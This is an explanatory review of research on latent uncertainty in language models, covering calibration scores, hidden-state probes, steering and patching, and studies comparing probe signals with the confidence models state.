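# Latent uncertainty and overconfident assertion in language models

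## Confidence, calibration and what it means for a model to encode doubt

A language model writes by predicting one small piece of text at a time, and it can state a wrong answer in the same tone as a right one. Yet many of those wrong answers look doubtful by other measures. The model may have given its words only a middling probability, it may change its answer when asked again, or its internal activity may resemble the activity that usually comes before a mistake. Latent uncertainty is doubt that an observer can measure in the model but a reader cannot find in the text.

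Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of an obscure nineteenth-century organist, repeating the question in ten fresh conversations. Four of the answers are 14 March, and the other six are scattered across the year. Each answer is a plain sentence with no hedge, and when the person asks how confident the model is, it answers 95%.

Several quantities here could be called the model's confidence. Four of the ten answers agree in meaning, so the sampled agreement is 40%. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 15 points, but 95% is far outside that margin. The token probability is the probability the network assigned to the words of its answer as it produced them. Sampled agreement and token probability both measure intrinsic confidence, because an observer can obtain them without asking the model how confident it is. The 95% is stated confidence, a term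 that also covers verbal hedges and refusals to answer. Decisiveness is how certain a sentence sounds to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1, and all ten sentences would score close to 1. The gap between the sampled agreement of 40% and the stated confidence of 95% needs explaining.

Real models behave much like this one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The 95% is realistic too. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 ratings were 90 or higher.

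### From question to answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position using information from that position and the ones before it. The list at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. Before the model wrote anything, Kazei recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, once at the input and once after every layer, giving 29 lists.

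The last layer's state at the last position determines the probability the model gives to each token in the vocabulary. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one after "New Orleans is in". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. If "March" gets 0.5 and "14" then gets 0.8, the date gets 0.4, and a program that draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities will produce it about four times in ten. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers often normalise this number for length so that long answers compare fairly with short ones. For a two-token date,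 that means taking the square root, which turns 0.4 into 0.63. Token probability also measures how likely the wording is, whatever it means. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B's refusals to answer were high-probability text because they were fluent, assertive statements of ignorance.

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and its parameters are adjusted to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant, typically by generating several answers to a prompt, collecting people's ratings of them and reinforcing the kind of answer that people rate highly. Birthdays are hard to learn in pretraining because no pattern links a person to a date. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text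 appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. Kazei's method is typical. It runs the model on several hundred questions, stores the hidden state at the end of each one, and labels each answer as correct, wrong or a refusal. It then compresses each hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 16, fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from them, and scores it on questions left out of the fitting. The model is unchanged, and the probe does not receive the question itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that a probe's score depends on the probe and the test data as well as on the model.

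Probes find only correlations, so researchers look for causes by intervening on the model's hidden states. Steering adds a chosen direction to those states while the model is generating. When Kazei pushed the states of Qwen3-1.7B along a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers, most of the wrong answers turned into the opening words of a refusal, though only about a third of those openings led to actual refusals. Patching copies hidden states from one run into another. An experimenter could take a state from the organist question, paste it into a run about a composer whose birthday the model always gets right, and see whether the stated confidence falls. If it does, the stated confidence depends on something in that state. Either intervention can cause generic disruption by creating conditions that don't occur in ordinary use, a possibility that *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*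 (2026) considers for its own experiments.

### Three scores, worked by hand

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so nobody can tell from the organist example alone that 95% was miscalibrated.

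The expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share correct − mean confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N the number overall. The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

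Brier = (1 / N) Σ (p − y)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Someone draws one correct and one wrong answer at random and bets that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", a term readers from psychology may know.

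Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the one about the organist, gets 20 right, and assigns 20% confidence to every answer. All 100 answers fall in one bin, where the mean confidence and the share correct are both 0.20, so the ECE is 0. For the Brier score, each of the 20 correct answers adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and each of the 80 wrong ones adds (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which gives an average of (12.8 + 3.2) / 100 = 0.16. The AUROC is 0.5 because correct and wrong answers all have the same confidence. The ECE is perfect even though the confidence scores don't help anyone tell which 20 answers to believe.

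Other ways of attaching confidence to the same 100 answers give very different results:

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all 100 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| 20% on all 100 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the 20 correct, 85% on the 80 wrong | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 60% on 20 answers (12 correct), 10% on the other 80 (8 correct) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

Lowering the confidence on every answer from 95% to 20% removes all the calibration error but leaves the AUROC unchanged, and it requires no information about any particular answer. The scheme with 95% and 85% has the opposite fault, since a cutoff at 90% would pick out every correct answer but a reader who took the numbers at face value would be badly misled. The last scheme is calibrated and also partly sorts the answers. Of the 1,600 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one scores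 higher in 864 and ties in 672, which gives an AUROC of 0.75 when each tie counts as half.

The Brier score depends on both qualities, and the Murphy decomposition, an identity from weather forecasting, separates them. The score equals the squared calibration error, minus a term for sorting called resolution, plus a constant that depends only on the share of answers that are correct. With 20 correct in 100, the constant is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The flat 20% forecaster has zero resolution and scores 0.16, while the 60-and-10 forecaster has a resolution of 0.04 and scores 0.12.

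This problem also occurs in practice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes methods based on temperature scaling, which flattens a model's probabilities by dividing the scores behind them by a constant. The fitted constants were mostly between 5 and 10, so confidence fell on every question. This lowered the ECE, but discrimination stayed poor. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern on 842 test items for which they had every kind of score. Verbal confidence had a better ECE than sampled agreement (0.037 against 0.070) but was much less informative, with half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). Once they had calibrated it, verbal confidence clustered near the average accuracy.

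ECE also depends on the number of bins. Ghosh and colleagues got 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10 for the same probe scores. An ECE figure would still be better than nothing, but developers tend not to publish any calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in nine reports on widely used model families, from Llama 3 to GPT-5.5. Research on calibration therefore relies heavily on open models, which outsiders can measure themselves.

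### Five senses of "encodes confidence"

Papers often state that a model encodes or represents its confidence, or knows when it is unsure. These claims differ considerably in strength, and five versions are worth distinguishing.

The weakest form of the claim that a model encodes doubt is that a probe can decode confidence from its hidden states better than a constant guess would, which can be a low bar. On Kazei's benchmark of 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 30% correctly, so always guessing that it failed would be right 70% of the time.

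A stronger claim is that the probe predicts correctness better than the question text alone does. Models tend to do badly on questions about last year's events or people with unusual names, and a classifier that sees only the words can learn this. For Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found that hidden states improved on such text-based predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. The margin was a more convincing 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), word statistics predicted the grade of evidence for medical claims better than the hidden states did. The paper's conclusion that researchers should reserve the word "represents" for signals that survive this kind of control seems right. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder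 version of the problem with probes that predicted whether repeated answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, a word-count classifier did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first became informative, though the probes improved at deeper layers.

Another claim is that hidden states hold information about uncertainty that the output probabilities lack. The last hidden state determines the next-token probabilities, so any doubt those probabilities show must also be present in the state. A probe therefore supports the claim only if it improves on a good predictor that already uses the outputs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) made this comparison in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* and found that hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

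None of this shows that the model uses the signal. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein set a similar requirement for calling an internal state belief-like, and they suggest testing for use by altering the state and checking whether behaviour changes as it should. This test can exclude signals that a probe detects. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that probes could read correctness and confidence from places in the network where steering and patching had no effect on the confidence the model stated.

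In the most demanding sense, encoding doubt means that the model can report its confidence. A plausible number is not enough. A model could learn from its training text that people are rarely sure of an obscure organist's birthday and answer "40%" for that reason alone, regardless of how much its own answers vary. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a definition by Comsa and Shanahan under which introspection requires a causal connection between the internal state and the report, so a correct 40% without that connection would be a good guess about models in general rather than introspection.

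The five senses do not nest perfectly. For example, a model might decline to answer whenever its output probabilities are spread out. Its doubt would then drive its behaviour even though its hidden states add no information beyond the outputs. Each sense needs its own evidence, and a high probe score is evidence only for the first.

### A probe for hard questions and a falsehood without doubt

If a model correctly answers 45 of 50 questions about famous people and 5 of 50 about obscure people, a probe that detects only whether the person is obscure, and so gives just two scores, reaches a high AUROC of 0.90 on all 100 questions. Yet the probe cannot tell the 5 right answers about obscure people from the 45 wrong ones.

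This probe passes as decodable, but whether it beats the question text is harder to settle than it seems. A word-count classifier fitted to a few hundred questions cannot learn which organists are famous, whereas the famous names appear thousands of times in the network's training text. The probe may therefore beat the text baseline fairly while registering only that a name is unfamiliar. Familiarity is real information about the model and a sensible reason for doubt. It may also affect the model's behavior, since Kazei cites work by Ferrando and colleagues on Gemma 2 in which features that respond to known entities suppress refusals. But a probe that registers only familiarity does not measure doubt about the particular answer.

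*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains that comparing a correct and a wrong answer to the same question removes the shortcut. In that study, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they could still separate two answers to the same question. The timing of the measurement also matters. The state at the last token of the prompt is identical in all ten organist conversations, because nothing has yet made them differ. A probe on that state can at best estimate the odds of a right date, and cannot identify which conversation will produce it.

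A widely repeated falsehood causes the opposite problem. Many texts claim that the colour red enrages bulls. A model that learned this claim might repeat it ten times out of ten, with a token probability near 1, and state 95% confidence when asked. The claim is false, but the stated confidence agrees with every intrinsic measure, and the model has no latent doubt to report or for a probe to find.

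The confidence in this falsehood could satisfy all five senses at once. A probe might decode information about it that the question text and output probabilities don't provide, it might determine whether the model answers, and the model might report it faithfully. On Harding's account, which allows for misrepresentation, a state can represent high confidence and still be mistaken about the world. Methods that look for doubt will therefore miss these errors. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Simhi and colleagues argue that uncertainty-based detection mostly fails on hallucinations with high certainty. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar result for probes. Probes trained to predict how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, while probes trained on correctness labels succeeded. The link between variation and error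 was especially weak on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

The successful probes may not have found the truth inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on any test set of settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to check online, and a probe may have learned one of those instead. A probe that had learned "widely believed" would label the story about the bull as true. In earlier work, they examined probes that scored above 80% on simple factual statements. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

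### Uncertainty is not error

The two cases differ because uncertainty and correctness are different properties. Uncertainty is about how the model's probability is spread over possible answers, while correctness is about whether the answer it gave is true. Confidence is useful because the two usually correlate over many questions, but a model can also be uncertain and correct, as in a lucky guess, or confident and wrong, as in the story about the bull.

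Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, examined this question in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with four options and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities over those options, which is near zero when one option has almost all the probability and highest when all four are equally likely. They then sorted the answers by whether the model was confident or uncertain and whether it was correct or incorrect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into thousands of features of which only a few are active at a time, to search for features that respond more strongly to confident or uncertain answers, and to correct or incorrect ones.

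Some features were associated with uncertainty alone, some with error alone and some with both. Switching off a single uncertainty-only feature lowered Llama's accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points. When the team switched off 137 of Llama's error-only features one at a time, 68% of them left accuracy practically unchanged. So a network can contain a sign of its own mistakes that it apparently doesn't use, at least on this task. However, the grouping depends on where the entropy cutoffs are set. When the team split the questions at the median entropy instead of comparing only the extremes, just 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed in that group.

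Models appear to act on their internal uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) concludes from experiments on Gemma 3 27B that internal confidence signals drive the model's decision to decline to answer, rather than any special access to whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the confidence a model reports corresponds more closely to whether it will later stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right.

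Uncertainty has more than one source. If the question had named only "John Smith", answers could vary because many people have that name, and more knowledge would not help. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and further training or a search could reduce it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard calibration scores don't distinguish between the two. Uncertainty about the organist's birthday is epistemic, as it is for most of the factual questions in this research.

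### Two explanations of the gap

There are two possible explanations for why the model states 95% when its answers agree only 40% of the time. The first is that training that rewards assertive answers teaches a model to write unhedged sentences and high numbers whatever its internal state. The doubt would then be available to the part of the network that writes the report, and a different reward could bring it out. The second is that the model cannot read its own uncertainty when it reports on itself. The 95% would then come from what such replies usually look like in text, and the doubt, though real and measurable, would not affect the report. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls the problem a "readout failure", meaning that the signal exists but the process that generates the text does not pass it on faithfully. Both explanations predict the same ten unhedged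 sentences about the organist, but they differ on what would happen if someone changed the reward, intervened on the hidden states, or compared the model's report with the guess of an outsider who had read the same text.

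## Evidence that hidden states predict errors the answer does not admit

Both explanations assume that the doubt exists somewhere in the network. An early way to look for it was to ask a model whether its own answer was true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of this method at Anthropic on pretrained models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. A model first answered a question. The researchers then put the question and answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and recorded the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration considerably, and showing the model several of its other attempts also helped on short-answer tasks. P(True) falls between intrinsic and stated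 confidence, because the experimenter asks the model about its answer but reads a probability that no user would see.

Their second measure, P(IK), for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of how likely it is to answer correctly. The team sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model to make this estimate through a small extra output. On unseen questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant material, although training had used only questions without such material. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

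P(IK) transferred unevenly to other tasks. When trained only on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on school maths problems and 0.606 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Even on arithmetic, its probabilities were less accurate than its ranking, with a Brier score of 0.194. That score fell to 0.042 when the training set included arithmetic and other tasks.

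To test whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is in general, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on the questions only the other got right. The second model's corresponding averages were 0.477 and 0.409. P(IK) therefore reflects something specific to the model, but the difference on these questions is only about six percentage points. Training P(IK) also adjusted the whole network, so the result shows what a model can learn to predict about itself but does not show what its hidden states contained before that training.

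Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a separate classifier on the hidden states of unmodified language models. Their dataset had 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran these through OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, trained the classifier on five topics, and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. Asking OPT whether the sentence was true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. But OPT had no instruction tuning, so asking it directly was a weak baseline.

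The paper also explains how a network could produce a falsehood and represent it as false only afterwards. A model writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening but hard to finish truthfully, and GPT-4 went on to claim that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet (it is the second largest). However, the experimenters supplied most of the test sentences, and probes of this kind can fail on something as simple as a negation. The result is therefore better evidence about how networks process true and false statements than about their uncertainty over their own answers.

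### Where in the answer the signal lies

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) examines which token a probe should read when a model answers freely. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Earlier studies had mostly probed the last token of the response or of the prompt. The experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without instruction tuning, on ten datasets.

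How well a probe predicts errors depends a lot on which token it reads. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response, and 0.85 at the answer itself. On maths questions, the figures were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92, in the same order. Llama gained less on trivia, from 0.81 at the last token to 0.83 at the answer. On most datasets, the signal was strong just after the question, faded as the model wrote its preamble, and peaked at the answer.

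Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other nine. Most scores were above chance, which earlier work had taken as a sign of one general truth signal. But the output probabilities alone did about as well in most cases. Probes transferred usefully only between tasks that require similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall, so a probe trained on trivia can't be relied on to detect errors in other kinds of tasks.

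Their most relevant result for latent uncertainty is that probes on hidden states detect scattered guessing much better than a consistent mistake. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise the pattern of answers from the hidden states of a single response. Across the four models, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, and between 0.59 and 0.67 for questions where the same wrong answer came up at least half the time. The organist's birthday belongs in the first group and the enraged bull in the second.

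### One probe study, step by step

Probe scores depend on many small decisions, all of which Di Cicco (2026) sets out in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. The study gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model. For each task, Di Cicco ran the model over the prompt and saved the hidden state at the last prompt token from each of the top eight layers, a list of 2,560 numbers per layer, before the model wrote its program.

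The labels came from each task's unit tests, which 178 programs passed and 266 failed, so nobody had to judge the answers. Di Cicco kept one attempt per task. With several, near-identical examples could have landed in both the training and test sets and inflated the score.

The tasks were then split at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The probe rescales each of the 2,560 numbers to a common range, compresses them into fewer dimensions that keep 95% of the variation, and fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. These steps use only the training tasks.

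Di Cicco chose the layer and penalty using only the training tasks. If the layer were chosen by its score on the test tasks, some of its lead over the other seven would be luck. Di Cicco divided the training tasks into five parts and scored every combination of layer and penalty on each part after fitting it on the other four, then evaluated the best combination once on the test tasks. The study repeated the whole procedure over 50 random splits. Layer 30 was chosen most often, in 16 of them, although the eight layers barely differed. The study did not need to search for the best token because it aimed to predict failure before the model had written anything.

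The average AUROC was 0.881. A probe could achieve part of this by detecting prompt length, which alone predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove this shortcut, Di Cicco fitted a straight line between prompt length and each of the 2,560 numbers, subtracted the line's prediction, and trained the probe on the remainder, which still gave an AUROC of 0.842.

So prompt length explains little of the result. Task difficulty could explain much more, since the tasks ranged from easy to hard and the study did not control for difficulty. Di Cicco also stopped each program at 1,024 tokens, so some of the predictable failures may be long programs that were cut off before they were complete.

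### Hidden knowledge and hidden doubt

Suppose the organist was born on 9 June, but the model answers "14 March". A probe that gives "14 March" a low score has detected doubt about that answer. It would be more surprising if a probe scored "9 June" above every other date, because the network would then contain the correct date despite answering with a wrong one.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the second idea into a measurement. For one question they collect many plausible answers, pair every correct one with every incorrect one, and count how often the correct one gets the higher score:

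K = pairs with the correct answer scored higher / all pairs

The score can come from anything the model computes. K measures external knowledge when the score uses the output probabilities, either the answer's token probability or P(True). It measures internal knowledge when the score comes from a probe on the model's hidden states as it reads the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge when its internal K exceeds its best external K by a statistically significant margin.

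One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores to six candidates:

| Candidate | Correct | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
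| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four, but the probe ranks both correct answers highest. It gives neither a high score, and even "Volvo Buses" scores below one half.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Internal K was higher than external K for all three main models, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap varied widely between models, from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In a smaller run on Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

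When none of the 1,000 samples matched the reference answer, the team added it to the list by hand. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced a correct answer in any sample. Some of these top rankings could be due to luck, especially where the samples contained few distinct wrong answers. Still, token probabilities would almost never have ranked these answers first.

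Most of the wrong answers showed no sign of a hidden correct one. Picking the candidate with the highest probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the reference answer was always among the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%, so the probe still gave a wrong answer the highest score on about two thirds of the questions.

Hidden doubt requires much less than hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe that labels single answers as right or wrong may be detecting uncertainty, and that recognising a wrong answer doesn't mean knowing the right one. A model could act on hidden doubt by hedging, which could make its answer more honest, and on hidden knowledge by giving a better answer.

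Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, gave two-option questions to GPT2-XL and GPT-J, models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, and compared the probability each model gave to its answer with the probability from a probe. In some disagreements the model was confident and the probe was unsure, which corresponds to hidden doubt. In others the model was confidently wrong and the probe was confidently right, which is closer to hidden knowledge. Earlier writers had likened these latter cases to lying, but they were rare on two of the three datasets and common only on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, where the probes also made many mistakes. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. Both models are weak by current standards, but the result suggests that hidden doubt is more common than hidden knowledge.

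### Probes against the number the model states

The most direct test compares the confidence a model states when asked with a probe on the same answers. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, ran this test on five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model rated its chance of answering correctly, answered, and then rated its answer. The questions covered factual recall, logic and maths. Kale trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of each request for a rating, just before the model writes its number.

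The probes did better than stated confidence throughout. After the model had answered, their AUROC was higher by 0.10 on factual recall, 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on maths, and their ECE was lower by 0.17, 0.18 and 0.06 respectively. Stated confidence still carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.71 on factual recall, depending on the model.

The AUROC figures are more reliable evidence here than the ECE figures. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a dataset. A model that rates every answer at 90% must then have an ECE of at least 0.25, and a probe trained on about a thousand labelled answers can avoid most of that error just by learning how often the model is right. Knowing that overall rate doesn't help the probe rank answers, so its better ranking must come from information about individual questions. That information was present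 in the network at the position where it was about to produce the rating, but the rating only partly reflected it.

The advantage of hidden-state classifiers is less uniform in other models. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers on the hidden state at the first token of the answer, for six open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the classifier predicted correctness more accurately than the model's own rating in five of the six. For Llama 2 13B, the classifier was right 68% of the time, while the rating was right 60% of the time, barely better than assuming every answer was correct. For Llama 3 8B, the rating was more accurate, at 79% against 76%. Some models' stated confidence evidently conveys most of what a simple classifier can extract.

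*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) makes a more dramatic claim on thinner evidence. The study asked two models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, questions about 100 photographs of food degraded by blur, glare, compression or darkness. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was usually near 0.5. SmolVLM rarely gave a usable confidence number. Token probability, which Ferdous calls internal confidence, had an AUROC of 0.92 or more for Qwen2-VL in most conditions. The study measured output probabilities and did not probe hidden states.

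Qwen2-VL got 99% of the clean photographs right, so the AUROC of 0.92 in that condition rests on a single error. The strongest glare is a fairer test because it produced 13 errors, and there token probability had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. Errors were most common in the darkest images, where accuracy fell to 22%, about what guessing among four options would give. Stated confidence remained at 0.87 in those images, and token probability no longer identified errors better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.62 against 0.68).

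### Before, during and after the answer

Part of the signal is there before the model writes anything. P(IK) and the probe on programming tasks both relied on the prompt alone.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its hidden states can also be probed during the reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,500 competition maths problems, half easy and half hard. A probe that read the hidden states after only four tokens of reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that combined the uncertainty of the next token with the length of the text so far never scored above 0.59.

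Much of that 0.84 reflects problem difficulty. Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a predictor based only on which half a problem came from would reach about 0.77. Scores within each half are more informative. After four tokens they were 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, and by token 32 they had risen to 0.84 and 0.76. These scores still show a clear early signal, but its meaning is uncertain because David cut off all output at 512 tokens. An answer could count as wrong because the model had not finished, so a probe might pick up early signs of a long solution.

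In Kale's experiments, probes that read hidden states after the answer outperformed probes that read them before it in all three subjects. Stated confidence also predicted correctness better after the answer, though the gain was usually smaller. On maths, the closed models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average AUROC of 0.61 when they rated their chances of being correct before answering and 0.77 when they rated a finished answer.

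Waiting for the answer costs computing time, and Kale tried to get the later signal early. The method, called distillation, first trains a probe on the hidden states after the answer. That probe gives each training question a confidence, say 0.8 or 0.3, and a second predictor learns to reproduce those confidences from the hidden states before the answer. In use, the second predictor needs only the question. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC figures were:

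| Subject | Probe before the answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The distilled predictor never sees the answer, so any signal it detects was already in the network before the answer was generated. An ordinary probe misses some of this signal, probably because right-or-wrong labels are a noisier training signal than graded confidence scores. On factual recall, distillation also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the probe applied after the answer.

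Kale reports that distillation beats an ordinary early probe even with 25 training examples. The comparison favours distillation, because the probe that supplied the confidences was trained on the full training set. Distilled predictors also worked on new datasets within the same subject, but they gave no consistent benefit across subjects, such as from factual recall to maths.

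## Whether hidden states reveal more than the output probabilities

A probe can score well using information that is also available outside the hidden states. It may only reproduce the token probabilities. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.3, that number already shows the uncertainty to anyone who can read it. Or the probe may detect hard questions, which could be learned from the text alone. Outperforming the model's stated confidence rules out neither possibility, because stated confidence is a weak baseline. Comparisons with stronger baselines have given mixed results. Orgad and colleagues found that output probabilities did about as well as probes tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, while Gekhman and colleagues found that probes ranked candidate answers clearly better than any score based on the output.

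The fair test is how much hidden states improve a good predictor built from the outputs. Suppose token probability has an AUROC of 0.80 and a probe on the hidden states has 0.82. If the two carry the same information, combining them will give about 0.82. If they make different mistakes, the combination might reach 0.88. Only the gain over 0.80 is evidence that the hidden states contain information the outputs don't.

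### The choice of baseline

A weak output baseline can make hidden states look more informative than they are. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty labelled questions to compute the average difference between a model's hidden states for correct and wrong answers. They scored each option of a new multiple-choice question by how far its hidden state lay along the direction of that difference. On factual benchmarks, in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, scoring this way identified the right option up to 32 percentage points more often than the output probabilities did. For judging single answers as right or wrong, the direction's AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the output probabilities.

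The output baseline was cloze scoring, which scores each option by the probability of its text given the question and can penalise a correct option for odd wording. A stronger baseline would list all the options in the prompt, each labelled with a letter, and compare the letters' probabilities, so that the model could compare the options with each other. Outperforming cloze scoring therefore doesn't show that hidden states contain more information than can be read from the output probabilities.

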